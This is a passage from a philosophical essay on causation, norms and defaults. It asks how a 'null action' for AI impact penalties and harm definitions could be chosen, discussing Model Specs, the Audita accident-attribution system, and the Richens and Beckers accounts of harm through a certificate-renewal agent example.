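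Hitchcock and Knobe argue that a concept that works like this is useful because judgments of actual causation tend to pick out good targets for intervention, and those are usually the abnormal factors. A causal model already implies what would happen under every intervention, but many of those interventions are pointless. A student who fails a test would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but she would do better to think about how much she drank the night before.

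The reason differs with the kind of norm:

- **Descriptive norms.** Suppose a journal rejects a paper because the reviewer hates the word "and". Finding a reviewer with ordinary views will help with future papers too. Removing every "and" will help only with this reviewer.
- **Moral norms and reasonable policies.** Stopping the professor from taking pens corrects something bad. Making the assistant go without a pen leaves the bad behaviour in place and inconveniences someone who did nothing wrong.
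- **Functional norms.** If Lauren oils the machines, the factory runs as its designers planned. If Jane does it instead, she may have to neglect her own work, and the two women will have to coordinate.

Hitchcock and Knobe claim only that the usefulness of finding the best targets for intervention justifies a concept of causation that is sensitive to norms. They do not define a cause as the best target, and they accept that using the concept will sometimes lead people to the wrong one. For example, a company might assign certificate renewals to an agent without giving it permission to install certificates. The agent would break the norm by failing to renew, but the best thing to change would be the company's allocation of jobs or permissions.

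### Blame and the meaning of "cause"

Other researchers attribute these effects to blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that people who want to blame someone exaggerate that person's causal role to support the blame. The philosopher Julia Driver suggests that people may avoid saying that the assistant caused the problem, even though it is true, because saying so in that context would sound like an accusation.

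The cases of the doctor and the red wire are Hitchcock and Knobe's main evidence against such explanations. Nobody can be to blame for a patient's recovery, and nobody would literally blame a wire. The wire is the better evidence, because people might have wanted to credit the doctor for the recovery. Hitchcock and Knobe add that trained philosophers, who are less likely to confuse causation with blame, gave similar answers.

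Livengood and Rose describe an experiment by Alicke, Rose and Bloom that supports the blame explanation. Participants read about a man called Turnbull who finds Edward Poole in his house and shoots him. Some were told that Poole was a doctor looking after the house, and others that he was an ex-convict who had broken in. The experimenters also varied how directly the shot led to Poole's death. Poole's character affected how participants rated Turnbull as a cause, and their ratings of how much blame Turnbull deserved statistically accounted for this effect.

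The shot was the same whoever Poole was, so something other than the pattern of counterfactual dependence affected these judgments. But the experiment doesn't clearly separate blame from norms, since shooting an innocent house-sitter also breaks a stronger norm than shooting a burglar. Livengood and Rose think some version of both explanations could be correct.

Sytsma and colleagues give a different explanation, in which people aren't making a mistake. If people use "cause" to mean something close to "is responsible for" when they talk about agents, we should expect norms to affect their answers. This explanation is less useful for the red wire, because Sytsma and colleagues offer it only for agents.

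These disagreements affect how we should test the theories of causation. Livengood and Rose discuss an experiment based on Hitchcock's 2007 rule. In the scenario, Lauren and Jane now work at a company whose unstable computer system crashes if more than one person logs in. Both log in, and it crashes. Participants rated Lauren, Jane and the system's instability as causes.

If the default is not to log in, returning either woman to her default prevents the crash. Each network is self-contained, so Hitchcock's rule counts both women as causes. If the default is to log in, the system crashes even when both women follow their defaults, so the networks are not self-contained and the crash depends on each woman only parasitically. Livengood and Rose report that the results fit the rule only if logging in is the default.

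However, Livengood and colleagues argue that under Hitchcock's theory, *not* logging in is the default, because logging in is a voluntary departure from rest. The participants may instead have treated logging in as the default because it was normal at work. If so, the resting-state default, which a designer could identify without norms, does not match ordinary judgment.

Livengood, Sytsma and Rose (2016), in *Following the FAD*, tested this theory along with Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition and Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering. None of the three matched people's judgments in several variations on a simple story. Livengood and colleagues conclude that the two theories with defaults could match those judgments if the defaults were based only on norms about what people should do, not on typicality. However, the defaults would then fail the independence test by design.

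### Blanchard and Schaffer's case against defaults

Many philosophers have thought a theory of causation should ignore such judgments. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right to single out one of them. David Lewis wrote that he had nothing to say about the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people pick one condition as the cause.

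Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer defend a theory of this kind in *Cause without Default* (2017). *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* (Fischer 2021) sets out their three arguments against adding defaults to causal models.

Blanchard and Schaffer argue that defaults are unnecessary because a well-built model already gives the right answers. Suppose a gardener fails to water some flowers and they die. They would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but few people would say that she caused their death. A theory with defaults can explain this by the fact that the Queen does not normally water other people's flowers. Blanchard and Schaffer instead apply a rule for building models, which is to leave out values that represent possibilities we aren't willing to take seriously. The Queen watering the flowers is not a serious possibility, so the model has no variable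 for it and she cannot be a cause.

They treat the isomorphism problem similarly. They suspect that when two cases share their equations but seem to have different causes, at least one of the models represents its case poorly, as the assassin and bodyguard model did before it gained an extra variable.

They also object that defaults are unclear. "Normal" covers several standards that can conflict, and a theorist can choose among them to get the desired verdict, so defaults "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise theory. Halpern and Hitchcock's flowers example partly supports this objection, since different normality orderings gave every rival verdict about the neighbour's omission.

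Their remaining argument is that people have a norm-free concept of causation, but biases interfere when they use it. On this view, the pens experiment shows people making a mistake, and a theory of causation should not copy it, just as a theory of geometry should not copy an optical illusion. The agreement of 327 philosophers is weak evidence against this view, since experts can share a bias. Whether people stand by these judgments after reflection would be better evidence.

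In *Invariance and Causation by Absence*, Blanchard (2021) leaves open how much normality contributes to judgments about absences compared with other features of a causal relationship, and considers this a question for experiments. Even a large contribution would not establish that normality belongs to causation itself, because a bias could also have a large effect on these judgments.

### Nappo's trains

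In *Causal Models and Default* (2016), Nappo also rejects normality orderings, but without relying on a view about psychology. Nappo argues that in many cases people know what the cause was but have no idea what the default is.

In one example, an automatic switch sends a train through the mountains or along the sea, with a 50% chance of each. Today the sea line is blocked, but the switch sends the train through the mountains, and it arrives. The switch's position was surely a cause of the arrival, but neither position is a default in any of the usual senses. Ranking whole worlds by normality may even rule out the switch's position as a cause. If trains normally arrive, the actual world is more normal than the witness, in which the train goes towards the sea and gets stuck, so the witness is inadmissible.

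Halpern and Hitchcock could reply with their rule that it is typical for a variable to obey its equation. A train heading for a blocked line typically does not arrive, so only the position of the switch could make one world less normal than the other. The equal odds are a reason to treat the two positions as equally normal, and equal normality is enough to admit the witness.

Nappo's next example is harder to answer. A train travelling at 250 km/h meets a red light that it would not have met at 225 km/h, so its speed seems to have caused it to stop. No odds justify ranking the two speeds as equally normal, and if they are incomparable in normality, the witness fails.

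In a third case, the switch sends the train towards a blocked mountain line, and engineers clear the line just in time. Suppose they clear it every day as a precaution. Clearing the line is then a typical event, and typical events can never count as causes under the ordering, as Beckers and Vennekens objected. Yet how routine the work is does not seem to affect people's judgment that the engineers caused the train to arrive. Nappo also infers that the theory predicts disagreement between people with different views of what is normal, even where people's judgments are firm.

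A defender of the ordering can always reply that another sense of "normal" applies, perhaps one in which a clear line is not the default for a blocked railway. Nappo objects that this lets the defender start from the verdict and "reverse-engineer" an ordering that produces it. Nappo concludes that structural equations are useful for representing causes but cannot give a complete theory of actual causation, with or without an ordering.

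Reverse-engineering the default from causal judgments would not help a designer choose a null action. To find out whether the agent's default is silence or renewal, the designer would first need to know which outages the agent caused, which is one of the things the default was supposed to determine.

### Fischer's use for defaults

Fischer accepts Blanchard and Schaffer's criticism of defaults as a solution to the isomorphism problem, but argues that their own method also depends on normality. Suppose someone believes that watering the flowers is the Queen's job and not the gardener's. Under Blanchard and Schaffer's rule, this person would build a model with a variable for the Queen and none for the gardener, so an odd view about norms would affect which variables the model includes. Fischer argues that if normality is unclear, it is better to confine it to the defaults.

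Halpern and Hitchcock claim that people can agree on a causal model and still disagree about causes because they have different normality orderings. Fischer doubts that this describes how philosophers disagree about omissions. Moore, for example, denies that omissions are causes, but he is unlikely to think that absences are always more normal than events, since people breathe more often than they don't. Fischer therefore argues that people *should* represent their disagreements by sharing a model and putting their disagreements about norms into the defaults.

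The main example is a dispute about rescue missions in the Mediterranean. Frontex, the European border agency, linked a rise in deaths at sea between 2015 and 2016 to rescue ships near the Libyan coast. It said the ships encouraged more people to attempt the crossing and let smugglers use more dangerous boats. Forensic Oceanography, a research group in London, disputed that link and pointed to other factors, such as the supply of seaworthy boats and the involvement of Libyan militias. It also said the rescue charities were filling a gap European states had left by withdrawing their own missions.

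The two sides disagree about facts, such as whether fewer rescue ships would have meant fewer crossings. They may also disagree about norms, such as whether the presence or absence of rescue missions is the default. If one side leaves a variable out of its model, we can't tell whether it thinks the factor made no difference or that changing it shouldn't be considered. We can tell which it means if both sides include the variable and state their defaults.

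The same method would help after the certificate outage. Suppose the company that built the agent publishes an analysis with no variable for renewal. The company might think that renewal would not have kept the site up, which engineers can test, or that nobody should have expected the agent to renew the certificate, which is a claim about the agent's job. If the model included the renewal variable R and stated its default, the customer would know which claim to challenge.

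This is a good reason to write defaults down, but not a reason to prefer one over another. Two people can record incompatible defaults in a shared model and still disagree, but the designer of an impact penalty has to choose one default.

### What is left of the null action

If Hitchcock and Knobe are right that norms belong in causal judgment, we can ask which behaviour those norms make the agent's default. The answer may be unique, as it was for Lauren, because someone gave her the job of oiling the machines. Defaults of this kind would pass the uniqueness test in the clearest cases, but they would fail the independence test because they depend on someone assigning the job. Defaults based on frequency would avoid that problem, but the pens experiments suggest that frequency often has less influence than rules when people judge an agent.

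If "cause" is partly a word for responsibility, a designer who takes the null action from people's causal judgments is taking it from their views about what the agent should have done. On Alicke's explanation, blame distorts causal judgments, so a default taken from them would depend partly on whom people wanted to blame.

If Blanchard and Schaffer are right, causation does not supply a null action. A well-built model of the certificate agent would include every serious possibility, so it would have separate values for renewing, messaging a person and staying silent. Its equations would specify what happens to the site in each case, but nothing in the model would mark one of these values as the default.

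We could still measure what the agent's behaviour caused, but only compared with an alternative that we name. Schaffer defends such a theory of causation, in which one event *rather than another* causes one outcome rather than another. If the on-call engineer was asleep and would have missed a message, the site went down rather than staying up because the agent stayed silent rather than renewing the certificate, but not because it stayed silent rather than sending a message. Both claims are true, and neither comparison is more correct, so the designer of an impact penalty would have to choose the comparison for some other reason.

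## Whose norms would set the default for an AI system

If a causal model doesn't supply a default, norms might. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, argues that we need norms to make sense of omissions. The argument is a dilemma that became well known through a 2005 article.

Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. Most people would say that Barry's omission caused the plant's death and that Carlos's didn't. But the plant would have lived if either man had watered it, so counterfactual dependence doesn't distinguish the two omissions. If dependence is enough for causation, Carlos is a cause, along with everyone else who didn't water the plant. But if omissions can't be causes, perhaps because a cause must pass energy to its effect, not even Barry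 is a cause.

Philosophers on each side have tried to explain common sense away. David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett suggest that Carlos's omission is a cause, but too irrelevant to mention. McGrath replies that Alice, if asked, would sincerely deny that Carlos caused the death. Helen Beebee suggests that no omission is a cause, and that people confuse causing an event with explaining it. But on her account of explanation, Carlos's omission explains the death just as well as Barry's does, so the confusion should lead people to name Carlos too.

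The obvious difference is that Barry was supposed to water the plant, but it is hard to say what "supposed to" means. Moral duty is too narrow, because an alarm clock has no duties but its failure to ring can make someone late. Reasonable expectations depend on people's evidence, which may be misleading. Suppose Larry promises to water the plant because he wants to see it die, and fakes evidence that Iris will water it. It would be reasonable to expect Iris to save the plant, but Larry's omission caused its death and hers didn't.

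McGrath settles on a broad notion of the normal, meaning what is supposed to happen under some standard. An omission caused an event if

1. both occurred,
2. the omitted act would have prevented the event, and
3. by at least one standard that applies to the situation, if something had prevented the event, it would have been normal for the omitted act to do so.

If an omission causes an event in this way, it also causes whatever follows from that event. The standards can come from promises, the design of artefacts, biology, laws of nature or someone's habits. They need not match what usually happens. For example, tadpoles are supposed to become frogs, although predators usually eat them first.

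Several standards can apply to the same thing. Biologically, lobsters are supposed to be on the sea floor, but in a fish shop they are supposed to be in the tank. Larry's lie is normal by the standard of his own habits but abnormal by the standard of promising. McGrath's rule can handle this because it requires an omission to be abnormal by only one standard, so Larry's promise makes his omission a cause whatever his habits are. Likewise, the certificate agent's failure to renew caused the outage if renewing was normal by the standard of its job, its instructions or its past behavior. An impact penalty can't use the rule this way, because the designer has to pick one standard when they conflict about what the agent normally does.

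*Absence and Abnormality*, a later article, presents counterexamples to the rule involving double prevention, in which one thing stops another from stopping an effect. For example, a bell may be built to ring whenever a signal stops. If a timer cuts the signal at five o'clock every day, as its maker intended, nothing abnormal has happened, but the missing signal still seems to be a cause of the ringing.

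In law, *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) calls for a fuller explanation of why omissions should count as causes rather than as a separate ground for responsibility. If they were a separate ground, the agent's duty to renew would bear directly on who is responsible for the outage, and a theory of causation wouldn't have to include it.

Lawyers connected causes with departures from the normal long before McGrath did. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré point out that custom often determines what is normal. People learn that nature will harm them unless they step in, so they develop routines such as storing water against drought. Once a routine is established, it counts as normal, and a failure to follow it looks like the cause of the harm. That is why we say the flowers died because the gardener didn't water them, rather than because the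 weather was dry.

Custom is an attractive source of defaults because no single designer sets it. Website owners renewed certificates before AI agents existed, so a missed renewal was already a departure from routine. But the custom is only that somebody renews the certificate, which doesn't settle whether the agent or the engineer who set it up should do it. AI agents are also too new to have many customs of their own.

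### Four sources of normality

For an AI system, a standard of normality could come from its purpose, from instructions and laws, from what its user expects, or from what such systems usually do. They give different answers for the certificate agent:

| Source | Who fixes it | Default when a certificate is due | Unique? | Independent of the designer's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The maker, or the company that gives the agent its job | Renew | Yes, if the agent has one job | No |
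| Instructions and law | Developers, operators, users, legislators and courts | Depends on the wording | Only if the rules cover the case | Laws can be; the designer's instructions are not |
| User's expectation | The user, influenced by the seller | Differs between users | Rarely | Partly |
| Usual behaviour | Whoever trained the systems and whoever decides which ones to count | The most frequent response | Usually, once someone has chosen the group | Only on a narrow reading |

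If an agent's purpose is to renew certificates, renewal is its default even if a bug stops it from ever renewing any, just as an unreliable alarm clock is still supposed to ring on time. But this purpose is only the designer's view of the job. Training does not give an AI system a purpose that nobody chose, like the one evolution gave hearts, because people choose what training rewards. A general-purpose model also has no single purpose. It might renew certificates for one company and write advertisements for another, and it has either job only because someone assigned it.

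Instructions can be more precise than a purpose, and they can include a way to settle conflicts. OpenAI (2025) ranked them in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Rules that nobody could override came first, followed by rules that only OpenAI could change, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines that context could override even without an explicit instruction.

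Suppose the company that built the certificate service tells the agent to renew every certificate, and a user tells it to ask before changing anything. The company's instruction ranks higher, so renewal is the default. If the company had given no instruction about certificates, the default would be to message the user. If nobody had given one, the ranking could not determine a default. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, acknowledges such gaps and says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where instructions don't address a situation. The default then depends on what training has taught the model about values.

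Laws come from outside the company, so a legal duty to keep a site running could pass the independence test. But the law may also leave the choice of norm to the company. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing how they intend a model to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that the description must cover the model's principles, how it should prioritise them and which topics it should refuse. A signatory must therefore state a norm, but it writes that norm itself.

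Users' expectations don't come directly from the designer either. A customer who bought "automatic renewal" expects the agent to renew certificates, while one who has always renewed them by hand may expect a reminder. Many users will have no expectation until a certificate expires and the site goes down. The seller influences users' expectations through its advertising and the product's past behavior.

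A designer might instead base the default on what the user *would* want on reflection. Under the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model may consider what a user would decide on reflection but should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. A default based on that prediction would come close to treating it as the user's decision.

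### What the usage statistics contain

Usual behaviour can set an agent's default only after someone decides which group the agent belongs to, although it seems the best hope for independence because anyone can count it. Suppose agents from many companies faced 1,000 certificates that were due for renewal. They renewed 600, messaged a person about 300 and stayed silent about 100. Across all the agents, the default is to renew. But if 300 of the certificates belonged to banks, and the agents messaged a person about 240 of those, the default for an agent that works at a bank is to send a message.

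The count also reflects developers' earlier decisions. After a language model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to behave as the developer wants. OpenAI trains its models to follow the principles in its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles. Suppose the developer of our agents retrains them to ask before changing a live website. For the next 1,000 certificates, the agents might send a message in 600 cases and renew in 300. The default would then have moved from renewing to messaging, although nothing about certificates or websites had changed.

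Training doesn't always succeed, so usage statistics mix a developer's intentions with its mistakes, and a count alone can't separate them. If agents often stay silent, the developer may have wanted them to, or it may have failed to train them properly. *SpecEval* notes significant gaps between developers' specifications and what their models do. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, quotes the same admission about the new version.

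On a narrow reading, the frequency default still passes the independence test, because an outside auditor could find it by counting what the agents do, without any view of what they should do. But a developer can't present it as neutral evidence about what its own agents do by default, because the developer's earlier decisions helped to produce it.

### The smuggling argument

We can turn these difficulties into a general argument against impact penalties:

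1. An impact penalty needs exactly one null action.
2. For an agent that uses tools or runs on a schedule, no physical test identifies one.
3. So the designer has to use a norm to identify it.
4. Every available norm depends on the designer's view of what the agent should do.
5. Impact penalties are supposed to work without that view.
6. So the designer smuggles into the penalty the very thing it was supposed to do without.

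Premise 1 is true of penalties that compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A penalty that compares the world with its starting state needs no null action, but that kind of penalty gave the sushi agent a reason to take a customer's dish off the belt.

Premise 2, that no physical test exists, is well supported for the certificate agent but less convincing for a chat model without tools, which can end its turn.

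Step 3 overlooks the possibility that a designer could choose silence because it is easy to program, without thinking that the agent *should* be silent. The choice would resemble a country's choice of which side of the road to drive on, except that either side works if everyone keeps to it, whereas the candidates for the null action have different drawbacks. If silence is the null action, the agent can lose reward for keeping a website up. A designer who knows this and still chooses silence has accepted that drawback, and will need a reason if a customer complains.

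Premise 4 is false as stated, because laws, customs and users' expectations can come from people other than the designer. It is harder to deny the weaker premise that the designer must choose between conflicting standards, usually based on a view of what the agent should do. For example, the agent's record may point to silence, its purpose to renewal, and its user's expectation to a message. The designer's view can therefore affect the penalty even when other people set all the standards.

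Premise 5 sets too high a standard for impact penalties. Their supporters hope that "have little impact" is *easier* to specify than the full range of human values, and it can be easier even if the designer has to specify some of those values. The designer can make renewal the null action with one line of a job description, and the penalty can still discourage the agent from deleting customers' files, which that line doesn't mention. I think this is worthwhile for an agent with one job. It becomes less so as the agent's work broadens, because a general assistant needs a default for every kind of situation it may meet, and supplying them all would mean writing much of a code of conduct.

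### Norms stated in the open

The best reply to the argument is that the norm behind a default doesn't have to be hidden. If a company publishes it, customers and critics can object to it, which gives the default some of the scrutiny it would get in court. If the norm comes from a law or from the user, the designer isn't hiding a norm of its own.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers a similar justification, connecting the Spec to the aim of AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Helping people understand the Spec is easier than giving them a share in deciding what it says. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them. Users can change many of the defaults, but they can't change the boundaries,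 only argue about them.

This reply answers the charge of concealment but doesn't help with the independence test, because what the company publishes is still a view of what the agent should do. The designer of a penalty may reasonably value openness over independence, but they are different goals.

### Inaction in the Model Spec

Published rules for AI models also show how easily "doing nothing" can seem safer than it is. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its model to "default to inaction" when two rules that nobody could override conflicted. OpenAI described those rules as mostly prohibitive, and an agent that does nothing will not usually break a prohibition, so inaction is an attractive fallback.

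Suppose the certificate agent has only two rules, never to reveal private data and never to change a live website without approval. Silence is always permitted under these rules. If we add a rule that the agent must keep the site up, silence is no longer always permitted, because the certificate may be due for renewal. But if the certificate expires while the agent stays silent, the site goes down under either set of rules. So inaction can always be permitted and still have effects, though a designer might hope for a baseline that has none. Inaction also isn't the only permitted option, since sending a polite message would break neither of the original rules.

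Refusing also differs from staying silent. The October 2025 version told the model to say explicitly when it could not fulfil an instruction. A refusal, like any other message, may prompt somebody to renew the certificate. If the agent writes nothing, perhaps nobody will find out until visitors can't reach the site.

OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz compared it with the previous version and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. The rule about controlling side effects moved down to a level where users can explicitly override it. A rule that users can't override now requires the model to treat "the side effects of its actions as real", even when the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz objects that this rule should cover all effects of the model's actions, not only side effects. The rule also mentions only actions, so it is unclear whether it covers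 an outage that results from the model's silence.

Other parts of the new version count against silence as a general default. According to Mowshowitz, the model should ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives when instructions are unclear, which for our agent means messaging a person. Newsroom America reports that the value the Spec calls care includes doing work that people can rely on. An agent that let certificates lapse without telling anyone would hardly meet that standard.

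### Audita's register of duties

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use an openly stated norm in software that investigates accidents among groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages, and a tamper-evident record stores them. After an accident, the software builds a causal model from the record. The model includes a variable for whether the agent sent each message. It includes a variable for a failure to act only if a registered duty required the action, such as a supervisor's duty to order a machine to halt.

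The software then looks for causes in three steps:

1. It discards any message whose intended effect never reached the outcome. This removes backups that played no part.
2. It applies a later version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. It looks for a minimal set X of messages or omissions such that changing them would have prevented the outcome, while another set W stays fixed at its actual values.
3. It reruns the events with the suspected cause changed, to check that the risk of the outcome falls.

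The degree of responsibility is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of variables in the two sets. Each agent receives the highest degree of any cause it took part in. If two agents each send a command that is enough to cause the accident, preventing it means changing both, so each agent gets 1/2. The final report also says which duties applied and who broke them, so it can name an agent that neglected its duty without affecting the outcome.

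If we register a duty for the certificate agent to renew, the model includes a variable for its silence. Changing that silence is enough to prevent the outage, so X has one member, W has none, and ρ = 1. If we don't register the duty, the model has no such variable, and the agent can't be a cause of the outage, however easily it could have prevented the outage. The norm affects the result through the choice of variables, as Fischer found in Blanchard and Schaffer's method.

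One experiment shows how many causes a duty can add. Du and Chen had a group of language models solve school mathematics problems. Some models, the solvers, proposed answers, and another, the aggregator, had a declared duty to combine them correctly. Du and Chen introduced faults and examined 145 failures. They had predicted that few failures would have joint causes, but 138 of the 145 were caused by both a solver's error and the aggregator's conduct. Fulfilling the aggregator's duty would have prevented nearly every failure, so breaking it was nearly always a cause.

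The other main test used simulated accidents based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Each method's error was the distance between the responsibility in its output and the correct answer. In the cases involving omissions, Audita's error was 0. Without its duties, its error was 0.5, the same as for a language model asked to name the culprit.

In a further 74 incidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered it to halt. Audita assigned blame to the omission alone every time. A method that removes one step at a time to test its effect always assigned blame to the only agent that had acted, although that agent had broken no rule. Language models assigned blame to an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of candidates included the agent that had failed to order the halt.

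The correct answers assume that responsibility for an omission depends on a duty, so the perfect scores show only that the software applies this idea accurately, not that the idea is right. The accidents were also simulated, and real factories may have duties that nobody thought to register.

When Du and Chen changed only the standard for deciding whether an agent has broken a duty, and kept the causal facts fixed, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must always be stated together with the standard used to reach it. Deleting a duty would have a larger effect, because the omission would also disappear from the causal model. The software never finds an agent culpable if that agent has kept all its registered duties. This protects agents that others try to frame, but it also gives a company a reason to register as few duties as it can.

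Even a complete register would not always identify a null action. If an agent has a duty to renew a certificate today, the register picks out renewal. But if the agent has no duties, everything it might do complies with the register, which then gives no basis for choosing between staying silent and playing chess.

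## Definitions of harm that take a default as an input

Several definitions of harm written with AI systems in mind take a default as an input from whoever uses them, rather than deriving one. We can therefore change only the default and see how much depends on it.

Discussions of harm usually start from the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an action harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Alice harmed him, though most people would say she only failed to benefit him. It also implies that everyone who could have given Bob a present but didn't has harmed him, much as counterfactual dependence made Carlos in Australia a cause of the plant's death.

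Two papers tried to repair the account by adding a default. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares the agent's action to a default action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares how the person fared to a default utility, which is a level of well-being.

### Harm relative to a default action

For an action a, a default action ā and a person's utility U, Richens and colleagues define

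harm = average of max(0, U under ā − U under a)

The maximum keeps only the cases in which the default would have gone better for the person. Benefit uses the same formula with the subtraction reversed. The average covers what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. To find the expected harm of an action, we also average over its possible outcomes.

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. An agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either. But if the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Half of the patients that treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm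 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm from the utility:

V = U − λ × harm

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent chooses treatment 1. Richens and colleagues say doctors make the same choice.

This choice depends on the default. In their model, a patient's chance of recovering untreated, of resisting treatment 1 and of being allergic to treatment 2 are independent, so we can repeat the calculation with other defaults:

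| Default action | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 | Agent's choice with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.1 | Treatment 1 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 | Treatment 1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.16 | 0 | Treatment 2 |

If a hospital usually gives treatment 2, and the designer takes this practice as the default, the harm-averse agent will keep giving it. One in ten patients will then die, even though they would have lived without any treatment.

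Richens and colleagues include a default action or policy in what they call a "harm query", along with a causal model, a utility function and, optionally, a choice of which causal paths to count. They offer no general method for choosing the default. They compare the choice to choosing a baseline in a medical trial, where the definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify which treatment to compare against.

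The comparison is reasonable, but their examples show that defaults tend to come from obligations. They say Alice has no ethical obligation to give Bob the golf clubs, so keeping them is the default and doesn't harm him. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, handing over the clubs is the default, and keeping them harms him. Similarly, a passer-by who doesn't treat a dying patient does no harm, but a doctor who neglects a duty to treat the patient does. Defaults chosen this way fail the independence test, because the causal model is the same within each pair and only the obligation differs.

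Medicine sometimes has a default that doesn't depend on anyone's duties. Richens and colleagues took a statistical model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and used a dose of zero as the default. The best dose fell from 19.3 mg a day with no harm aversion to 17.3 mg with harm aversion set to λ = 100. In their model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. "Harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug, so side effects don't count. Zero is also a more obvious default for a new patient than for someone who has taken the drug for years, whose current dose is an equally plausible baseline.

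Another of their examples is an AI assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment. The expected return is $100, but the actual return varies widely. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. If leaving the investment alone is the default, a sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, because it can't leave Alice worse off than the default. An assistant that merely avoids risk never makes the trade. It rescales or cancels the investment instead, because its objective penalizes market swings that it didn't cause. But if cancelling is the default, it is the only option with no expected harm, so a sufficiently harm-averse assistant returns the $80.

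Even with a default, we can't measure harm from outcomes alone. When one patient in five dies on either treatment, survival rates don't show how many of those who died would have lived untreated. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a similar limit for the harm that an AI system's internal model predicts. An observer who supplies a baseline and watches the system's behaviour can usually work out only a range for the predicted harm.

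### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers and colleagues add two things to a causal model: a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d. An action harms a person if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms her if it meets all three with the same alternative action:

- H1. The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- H2. Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.
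- H3. The actual outcome is no better than what would have happened under that alternative.

"Caused" in H2 refers to a later version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets us hold other variables at their actual values while we change the action.

In one of their examples, a customer decides not to tip a waiter. Suppose the waiter's utility is 0.6 with a tip and 0.5 without one. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, the default utility is 0.6. The waiter's utility is below the default, and tipping would have produced a better outcome, so the customer harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default utility is 0.5. The waiter's utility is not below that, so H1 fails and the customer did no harm. The equations, events and utilities are the same in both places and only the default differs, so this is another case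 of the isomorphism problem.

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default utility. They say that many factors can affect it and that reasonable people can disagree about it, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. For example, people disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain harms the patient, and Beckers and colleagues represent this as a disagreement about the default utility.

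That is hard to accept in the simplest model, where the doctor's only alternative is to let the patient live on in pain. If living on would have been worse for the patient than death, H2 fails and the doctor did no harm, whatever the default. The default matters only if living on would have been better, which many defenders of euthanasia would deny. Much of this disagreement seems to be about the utilities.

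Their main example concerns an autonomous car that finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. It would hit the stationary car in 8 seconds, but its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car, and let the default utility be 1.

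H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. To check H2, we suppose that the autonomous car did not intervene, but hold fixed that it never hit the stationary car. Bob would then have been unhurt, so H2 holds too. H3 fails because, with nothing held fixed, the crash would have been worse without the intervention. The autonomous car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

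Bob replies that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we add "alert Bob" to the list of actions, all three conditions hold and the car strictly harmed him. The default utility has not changed, so applying the definition requires deciding which alternatives to include as well as setting a default.

### The doctor who follows the guidelines

Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent that performs the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The obvious default is to follow the guidelines, which is what the doctor did. The formula then compares the action with itself and gives zero harm, even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient, if only by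 accident.

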